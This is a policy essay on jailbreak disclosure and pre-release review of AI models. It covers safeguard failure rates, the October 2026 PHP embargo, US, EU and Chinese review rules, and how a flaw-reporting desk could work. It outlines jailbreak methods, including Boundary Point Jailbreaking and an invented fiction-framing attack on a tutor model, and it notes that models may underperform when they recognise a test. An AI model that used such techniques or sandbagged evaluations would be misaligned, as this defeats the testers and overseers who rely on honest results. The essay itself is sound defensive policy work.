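A safeguard with a high blocking rate can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose it blocks a technique 99% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Raising the blocking rate to 99.9% cuts that chance to about 10%, but with 1,000 tries it returns to about 63%.

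Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, which is in this range. The example still doesn't show the real risk. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give too little detail to help an attacker. Attempts are also not independent. Repeating the same words may get the same refusal every time, but someone who learns from each refusal may succeed much more than 1% of the time.

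The developer can also see the failed attempts. In the example, an attacker needs 100 tries on average to succeed once, which leaves about 99 blocked requests on record. If the developer closed every account after ten blocked requests, an attacker's chance of succeeding with any one account would be just under 10%. A reviewer should therefore ask what happens to an account after its first few blocked requests, and how easily a banned user can open another.

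Chance also makes a flaw harder to reproduce, because the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may wrongly dismiss the report. Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports state how often the bad output appears. Checking a fix also takes many tries. If the tries are independent, a tester needs about 300 blocked tries in a row to be 95% confident that a technique now works less than 1% of the time.

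### Blocking a jailbreak also blocks useful work

A memory error in a web server is of no use to the server's owner, but the skill that a jailbreak unlocks often has legitimate uses. A defender trying to fix a vulnerability may type the same request as an attacker trying to exploit it. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block such ambiguous requests along with plainly dangerous ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. The classifiers also block a safety margin of probably harmless requests, and Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

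This is a major drawback when misuse is rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, the filter would refuse about 100 harmless ones. Even if it also caught the harmful one, only about one refusal in a hundred would prevent harm. If the error rate were 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's two-stage system flagged in the test by Cunningham and colleagues, the filter would refuse only about five harmless requests for each harmful one.

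Anthropic does not say how many extra false positives its new Fable 5 classifier produces in routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. A reviewer who looked only at the 99% figure would miss these false positives. Any blocking rate should come with a false positive rate, measured on the work that the classifier is most likely to interrupt.

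Making a filter more precise takes time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes several weeks of work on a classifier that had blocked too much. The company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. A jailbreak may therefore need a blunt fix quickly and a more precise one some weeks later.

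### The dispute over how long a fix takes

Google does not accept jailbreaks in its vulnerability disclosure programme and relies on the reporting buttons in its products. It argues that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this statement, disagree and write that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

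Each side is probably right about a different task. Anthropic took under three weeks to train a classifier against Amazon's technique and satisfy the government with it, so a developer can block a known technique fairly fast. OpenAI's months of work with UK AISI support Google's view that making a model resistant to attack in general takes far longer. Judging the quick methods requires knowing whether they also stop an attacker who has studied the new defence, and how many harmless requests they block.

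Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, that doesn't justify its policy of turning reports away. A developer can't begin long-term work on a technique it has never heard of, so a slow repair is a reason to accept the report and agree on a longer embargo or several rounds of fixes.

### Severity, spread and publication

A CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw in a particular product. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, rated two flaws at 9.2 (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). They did not have to ask whether criminals had other ways into the same servers. The severity of a jailbreak, however, depends largely on what an attacker could do without it. If an unprotected model would give the same help, the jailbreak adds little, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5. The same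 jailbreak can therefore become less serious as open-weight models catch up.

One technique may exploit flaws in several developers' models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable and warn that they make publishing before a fix riskier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

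Software from different companies can contain the same flaw, as can different language models. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls the first large-scale disclosure, in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Many companies had to prepare patches together, but they could inspect their own products for the faulty design. Two language models may share a weakness without sharing any code, so someone has to test each model with the technique that exploits it to learn which developers to warn. Companies that build products on those models, often without telling the public, may also need a warning.

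Software companies publish flaws partly because users have to install the patch, whereas the developer of a hosted model can make the fix on its own servers. Publication still helps other developers protect their models and lets outsiders check whether the fix works, but it also gives attackers a starting point. Even if a classifier stops 99% of attempts that use a published technique, attackers can search for wordings that get through or try the technique on a competitor's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

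The developer of an open-weight model can't finish repairing a flaw after release, because it can't recall the published copies. Software companies have a similar problem with customers who never update, but those customers have good reason to install a patch because they are the potential victims. With an open-weight model, the person who would have to install the new safeguard may be the attacker.

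### The PHP fixes of October 2026

Software embargoes have become harder to keep. PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit, a PHP developer noticed signs that PHP could corrupt its memory if a request hit a memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to exploit this, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

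On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme for open-source projects, reported a way to exploit the problem, which the maintainers had failed to resolve in two years. The exploit allowed an attacker to run code on PHP servers without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and another security firm, Wiz, sent further ways to attack it on 24 August.

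The maintainers planned to release the patches on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. That was within Project Zero's limit but well past CERT/CC's usual one. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' CVE identifiers appeared on a public forum, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after they announced the new date, Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning, Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in confidence, published the fix more than six hours before the agreed time.

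Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation accused the company of breaking the embargo unilaterally and said its team had found no working public exploit. Both statements may be true, because an attacker can use an exploit without publishing it. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, and before the identifiers leaked.

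Lorenc also said that after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, Chainguard's team used a frontier model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris concludes, "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." If so, Project Zero's early announcements, which name the affected product, may reveal more now than they did when the trial began.

Other maintainers had expected this. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, wrote in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the processes for coordinated disclosure were "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports. Tarreau (2026), replying in the same discussion, quotes an earlier message in which Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security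 team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw whose finder had negotiated a five-day embargo. Other people had found the flaw independently and broke the embargo within hours. The time defenders have after a patch ships has also shrunk. In 2008, the details of Kaminsky's flaw leaked 13 days after the patches shipped. The Decoder reports a case in which AI turned a patch into a working exploit in half an hour, a job that used to take experienced engineers days.

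The PHP case ended fairly well. Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted. Krazit (2026) reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many sites had gone offline as a precaution, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The embargo failed, but it was still useful because the maintainers had spent ten weeks on the patches and could release them a day early. They had also said publicly that they would release even sooner if details came out or attacks began. An agency that keeps a jailbreak secret should decide at the start what would end the embargo early, and the developer should have a temporary block ready in case that happens.

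## Deciding which models are reviewed, and by whom

A government planning pre-release reviews has to choose which models to ask for, who will examine them and what the developer should hand over. In the United States, the starting point is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order covers models' hacking ability in some detail but doesn't address other dangers.

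### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian government networks) develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
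2. A developer may ask whether a model still under development passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before a planned release.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

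Developers take part voluntarily. Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The clause limits only that section, so the government kept its export control powers, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the review windows and partner lists could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", and this seems to have happened within weeks. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that developers would need explicit government approval for their partner lists, although the order provides only for collaboration on them. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases at all.

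The order also leaves a gap between the second and third steps. The NSA can't tell whether a model passes the threshold without testing it, but the order provides for access only to models that have already passed it. A developer will therefore have to let the NSA use the model before the 30 days begin, on terms that the order doesn't set. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the government has no deadline for responding and has to share its assessments only "as appropriate". Because the record is classified and there is no published standard, a developer has little basis for contesting a designation.

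Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers, which extend to biological and chemical risks. A developer may therefore have to deal with two sets of testers working under different rules.

### When the 30 days end

The order gives the government access to a model for at most 30 days, ending when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The law firm Latham & Watkins reads it the same way and notes that the order never defines a trusted partner. Press accounts differ on when the period ends. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the access 30 days before public release, which is a later endpoint than the one in the order.

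Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partner companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January. If the period ended at public release instead, access would begin on 2 March, a day after the partners got the model. The earlier date fits the order's purpose, since officials want to help choose the partners and secure government systems before the model spreads.

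Partners often receive a version with fewer protections than the public will get, as they did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A review that finished before the partner release could therefore measure the model's abilities well but miss the classifiers that the developer adds for the public version. The Fable 5 dispute was about those classifiers. A designer should plan a second, shorter review of the public version once its safeguards are final.

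The order also doesn't address what happens when a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public. The sensible reading is that the 30 days then end at public release, because that is when others first get the model, but a written framework should settle the point.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is the rule for which models need a review. A good trigger gives the developer and the reviewers early warning, is hard to evade and catches dangerous models. None of the common choices does all three.

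| Trigger | When the developer knows | How a developer could stay below it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Train a small model on a larger model's answers | Abilities gained from better methods or from more computing time per answer |
| Public benchmark score | During or after training | Submit a version that underperforms | Dangers the benchmark does not test |
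| Classified threshold | After the government's test | Submit a version that underperforms | Dangers outside the secret tests |
| Developer's own judgement | At any time | Decide that the model is safe enough | Dangers the developer has reason to play down |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on), and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters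 trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below Biden's.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, which gives a reviewing body months to prepare. But compute measures how much work went into a model and indicates little about what the model can do. As training methods improve, a later model can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses models it was meant to catch. It also catches large models that have no unusual ability to do harm.

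Benchmark scores come closer to what a government wants to know, but they depend on how testers run the test. A model with good hacking tools and ten attempts at each task will score higher than the same model with no tools and one attempt. If the threshold doesn't specify these conditions, a developer can choose ones that keep the score low. The score may also be low without the developer intending it, because a model that recognises a test may underperform.

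Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them and avoids revealing which attacks the government fears most. But it also means that a company can't work out in advance whether its model is covered. Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with strong hacking skills to expect that they will have to ask. An agency could reduce this uncertainty by setting a score on a public benchmark above which a developer should submit its model for the classified test. Companies whose models score well below that threshold could then plan their launches without waiting for an answer.

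The developer's own judgement can work well. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, before the order existed, so no official threshold could have required it. Developers also see odd behaviour during training that no benchmark would pick up. However, a company that is short of money or behind its rivals has strong reasons to overlook warning signs, and a trigger matters most for such companies.

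It is probably best to use an early, crude measure to decide which developers have to contact the reviewers, and a capability test to decide which models get a full review. The first threshold can be low, because a false alarm at that stage leads only to a conversation and a short test. The reviewers also need the power to request a model that falls below both thresholds, in case a developer or an outsider notices something the thresholds missed.

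The rule should also cover updates. Developers now release new versions every few months, and the order has no test for when a revised model needs another review. A small change to the weights may matter less than a new tool that lets the model act on other computers. A reviewer could ask for a new submission when a version's score rises by a set amount, or when the developer gives the model new powers to act or loosens its safeguards.

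### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. The proposal concerns the pace of development, but a government could use the same measure to trigger a review.

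Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If the passage has N tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value.

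Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it with little compute throughout training, long before the model is good enough for a hacking test. It also improves gradually, whereas a score on a set of hacking tasks may stay at zero for months and then jump.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, such as getting a program to work. The model can become much better at those tasks without becoming better at predicting text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model's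 skills without crossing the limit.

Kaplan's objection is strong because much of the hacking skill that worries governments could come from training of this kind. Some of the gaming is easier to prevent. Reviewers can use recent, unpublished text that the developer can't have trained on. They can also measure prediction per character, because perplexities per token are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. They would still have to specify which version of the model to measure, because training a model to behave as an assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity could be useful alongside compute for early notice that a powerful model is coming, but it is a poor basis for exempting a model from review.

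### Open-weight and foreign models

The US government apparently does not plan to review open-weight models. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a press report that White House officials told leading AI companies they would examine closed models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and leave out others. This seems odd at first, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but not an open-weight one.

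A reasonable argument for the policy is that open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by several months in hacking, so reviewers with little time may learn of each new ability sooner by testing closed models. But the same ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its safeguards. American developers of open-weight models could also accept a voluntary invitation as easily as Anthropic can, and excluding them saves the government only the cost of testing.

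Foreign models are harder to review before release. A Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and the order gives the NSA no power to demand one. Testers can still download an open-weight model on the day it appears, and CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. By then it is too late to change the release, but testers can warn defenders which kinds of attack are about to become easier. If a foreign model stays on its developer's servers, testers can buy access like any other customer, but they will see only the version with safeguards.

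A government with a large market can also apply its rules to everyone who sells there, as the European Union and China do.

### Access by consent, by law and by filing

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model when the developer places it on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will pass. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties but not from those that come with systemic risk, so European coverage of open-weight models is wider than American coverage.

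The law sets the duties, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a model report for the Commission's AI Office. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company must also update the report when the risks change.

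European officials may therefore receive the full report after the public has the model. The developer must do its own review before release, and the officials check that review. The officials have stronger powers after release. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking the rules. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or recall it.

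China's rules come closest to prior approval. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, a company needs to complete the filing before it launches the service publicly. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public.

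| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order and voluntary agreements | Binding law, with a voluntary code on how to comply | Binding rules for public services |
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | 10^25 training operations, or designation | Ability to shape opinion or mobilise people |
| What officials receive | Access to the model | A written report | A security assessment and details of the algorithm |
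| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | By market release, with some delay possible | In practice, before public launch |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty under the order | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials can order the service to stop |

The Chinese process largely covers content, including political content. A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, called for at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. An official would learn little from these tests about whether a model could break into a bank's computer systems. But the limit on wrongful refusals is worth copying, because it makes the developer measure them before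 launch instead of leaving users to discover them.

American testers can use the model itself early, but only if the developer agrees. The AI Office can compel a company to cooperate, but it starts from the company's own description of its tests. A government could combine the two approaches by making notification and a written report compulsory and reserving hands-on testing for the models that look most dangerous. American legislators are considering stronger rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions Californian proposals for independent monitors inside AI companies and a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

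### What the developer should hand over

Testers need at least two versions of the model, one with its safeguards reduced or removed and one with the safeguards that users will have. If the first completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the second completed three, testers who saw only the second result couldn't tell whether the safeguards were good or the model was weak. The developer should also identify the exact version it submitted and report any changes before launch, because otherwise the testers may approve a safety classifier that is never released.

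The developer's own results should come with the conditions of each test, including the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Failed tests are also useful, because if the developer spent a month failing to get a model to write a certain kind of exploit, the testers can begin with other methods. The testers should also see samples of the full transcripts, because they can't tell from a score whether the model lacked the skill, refused or ran out of time.

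A lack of computing time can limit what a review finds. A test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and five million tokens per attempt uses 10 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, one run would cost $200,000. Forty such runs would cost $8 million, and CAISI's annual budget is $10 million. A small agency that had to pay commercial prices would run shorter tests, which can make a capable model look harmless. The developer should therefore supply the computing free of charge and lift the usage limits that apply to ordinary customers.

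Testers also need a named engineer who can answer questions the same day. A wrong setting or a broken tool can make a model seem less capable than it is, and the testers may not recognise the mistake without help. The engineer should explain how the safeguards work and correct technical faults, but shouldn't choose the tests or see them in advance.

The agency should keep access to the submitted version after launch. When somebody later reports a jailbreak, the testers can immediately try it on both the submitted and released versions and compare the results with their earlier ones.

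Developers will hesitate to give all this to a government without firm confidentiality terms. The order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it does not specify what those rules must contain. Under its final section, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wants a remedy if a tester leaks its model needs a separate agreement that provides one.

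Ropes & Gray calls the choice of the NSA significant because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it could have its own uses for a model that hacks well. An agreement should therefore state whether the agency may use a submitted model for anything besides testing, what happens to any software vulnerabilities the model finds during testing, and who may see the results. Terms that are too strict could prevent testers from warning another developer about a shared weakness or comparing findings with an allied government.

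### Which office tests, and which government goes first

The American government has not clearly settled which of its offices should lead. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials believe the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI has years of experience with the developers, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader. The NSA knows far more about hacking and can test against classified systems, though that doesn't qualify it to judge biological risks. Dividing the reviews by subject would make sense if one office received every submission and passed it to the right specialists.

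In October the White House added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA officer who signed the open letter about Fable 5, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require working with the government.

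Private auditors could also do some of the review. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for an independent external auditor or evaluator. The auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls are working and sends its reports to a committee of the company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such an auditor could save government testers some work, for example by confirming that the developer ran the tests it reported. But the accord creates no legal duties, and the auditor reports to the company it is checking.

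Governments also compete over who sees a model first. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give its new Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute.

Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on 24 September that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) summarises their report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners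 received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Britain had tested earlier models, including Fable 5, before their release, but it may have done so after the Americans.

The wording of the executive order somewhat supports the request, depending on the meaning of "other trusted partners", which nobody has defined. If the term includes foreign testing institutes, the order already allows for the US government to see a model up to 30 days before they do. But the term may cover only the companies and public bodies that use a model to defend their networks, in which case the order has no bearing on British testing.

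On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, describes the original request as a bar on sharing models before release, whereas Politico had described a bar on sharing them before American testing. Under Politico's version, Britain could still have tested a model before its public release if the Americans finished in time. The report of the reversal doesn't settle whether Washington still expects to test models first.

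The case for the United States reviewing models first is that another government's testers could also leak a dangerous model, and that the United States has more power over the companies if something goes wrong. A head start of a few days would cover the most urgent checks on government networks. A full American review followed by a full British one would take much longer, and developers in a hurry would be tempted to skip the British review. They would then lose the British testers, who are particularly capable and have a budget several times CAISI's.

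A better arrangement would let both governments test at the same time after a short, fixed American head start. The NSA could test attacks on classified systems while UK AISI attacked the safeguards, and each could repeat a few of the other's tests to catch mistakes. The developer would answer most technical questions once, and neither government would have to rely entirely on the other's conclusion that a model was safe to release.

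## Receiving reports of flaws

Outsiders find many of the flaws in AI models, usually after release. A government that wants to hear about them needs an intake desk to receive each report, record it and pass it to someone who can act. Nobody ran such a desk for Fable 5 in June 2026, and Amazon's finding reached the treasury secretary through the company's chief executive. A developer, an agency or an independent body could run one, and the daily work would be much the same in each case.

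### From first contact to warning

The desk needs one public address that a stranger can find in a few minutes. Websites conventionally provide this in a short text file in a standard place. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and to the company's rules for researchers, and it expires on 31 December 2026. If the expiry date has passed, a finder knows that reports may be going unread. Without a public address, finders call whoever they know, so a student with a serious finding but no contacts may reach no one.

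Some reports contain the dangerous information that a model's safeguards are meant to withhold. If a model has given working instructions for a nerve agent, the reporter shouldn't send the transcript by ordinary email, which leaves copies in several inboxes and backups. The reporter should put a harmless summary on the form and send the full prompts and answers through an encrypted upload that only a few named people can open.

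Sexual images of children need different handling, because possessing or submitting them can be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that few gave any guidance on this. Child-safety experts advised directing such evidence to the authorities and accepting only reports that leave it out.

The desk should answer every report with a receipt that gives the date, a case number and the name of the person responsible. This prevents later arguments about who knew what and when. A receipt can also record a report's contents while keeping them secret. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that, for software flaws its models find, the company computes a hash, a short string derived from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the string, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the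 wording hasn't changed. If a desk published the string on the day a report arrived, the reporter could later prove what the report contained without having revealed anything in the meantime.

Each technique should have one case number, so that three people who report the same technique get three receipts but the same number. Otherwise officials can't tell six flaws from one flaw that six companies have found. Automated attacks make this harder because one method can produce many wordings. CNAS describes one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI developed in February 2026. The attacker randomly distorts a batch of forbidden requests until some get through, then adjusts text added to the requests to raise the share that gets through while gradually removing the distortion. The desk therefore needs to log the method and test variants of it.

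A named owner prevents a case from getting stuck when the security and content teams each consider it the other's problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to contact people they knew inside companies to get findings to the right team. The owner also needs a deputy to cover holidays, because jailbreaks still spread then.

Next, the desk tries to reproduce the flaw on the same version of the model with the same settings. This screens out hoaxes and honest mistakes and gives engineers a baseline for judging a fix. If the technique works, the desk tries it on other developers' models and warns every affected company at the same time. Longpre and Zhu's survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Each warning increases the number of people who could leak the technique, so it should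 leave out the dangerous answers. A developer that needs them can reproduce them on its own model.

### What a report should contain

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws. Longpre and Appel list its main fields as the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, how often any bad answers occur, and tags that help the recipient set priorities.

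The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted for the later survey wanted more detail about the system. The same Claude model, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Yet most forms had a field only for the model's name. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT/CC and Google had a field for this.

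Even a detailed form can produce a confusing report. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the main results in its description concern two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Staff who received it would have to ask the sender to clarify before testing anything.

Here is how a complete report might look for Tern 2, an imaginary homework tutor that is supposed to explain methods without giving finished answers.

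| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Tern 2, version of 3 November 2026 |
| Access | Developer's website, free account, from Ireland |
| Settings | Defaults, web search off, new conversation for each try |
| Rule broken | No finished answers to homework |
| Method | Ask for a scene in which a teacher reads the answer aloud (exact wording attached) |
| Tries and successes | 26 finished answers in 40 tries, with a different algebra problem each time |
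| Same problems without the scene | 0 finished answers in 40 tries |
| What the reporter obtained | Full worked answers, 24 of them correct |
| Available elsewhere | Yes, from free algebra programs |
| Other models tried | Tern 1: 31 in 40. Plover 5, from another company: 0 in 40 |
| Who already knows | The reporter and one colleague; blog post planned for 1 February 2027 |
| Harm so far | None known |
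| Records | Identifiers of all the conversations, so that the developer can find them in its logs |

The technique worked 65% of the time. At that rate, an engineer who tries it five times has about a 0.5% chance of failing every time. If all five attempts fail, the engineer should suspect a different version, a different setting or a fix the developer has already made, and ask the reporter before closing the case.

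The technique may still work on Plover 5, even though it failed in all 40 attempts. A technique that works 5% of the time has about a 13% chance of failing 40 times in a row, so the desk should test Plover further before deciding not to warn its developer. The desk can use the date of the planned blog post as its target.

Few strangers will fill in all of this. The number of fields in the surveyed systems ranged from seven, on one of OpenAI's forms, to 53, on a form run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A desk could require only the model and version, what happened, how to repeat it, the number of tries and who else knows about it, and let the person responsible for the case collect the rest. A contact address should be optional, because some finders will have broken a developer's terms of use to find the flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

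### Where finders could report in August 2026

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers' channels for reporting flaws. Both look for jailbreaks professionally, so they know the channels first-hand and would also benefit from better ones.

| Developer | Jailbreak reports | Route |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts some about biological, chemical and similar weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants |
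| Anthropic | Accepts some about such weapons, and about hacking with Fable 5 | Bounty programme for accepted applicants; open programme for Fable 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Excludes them from its vulnerability programme | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excludes them from its bounty programme | An email address |
| Meta | Excludes them from its vulnerability programme | None that they describe |

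Google's buttons let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it, and the user gets no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Someone may have read the report and fixed the flaw, but Barton-Cooper had no case number to quote and nobody to ask. This is one person's experience with one report, but the danger reported was about as serious as any a jailbreak can reveal.

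In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form that anyone could use to report a universal jailbreak that drew out information about biological threats. If the form was still open in August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. However, a narrow jailbreak about chemical weapons would not have fitted the form. Anthropic's software bounty and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* give two more email addresses, so even at the developer with the most channels, a finder has to work out which one applies. Many of the researchers whom Longpre and Zhu's team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any reporting channels.

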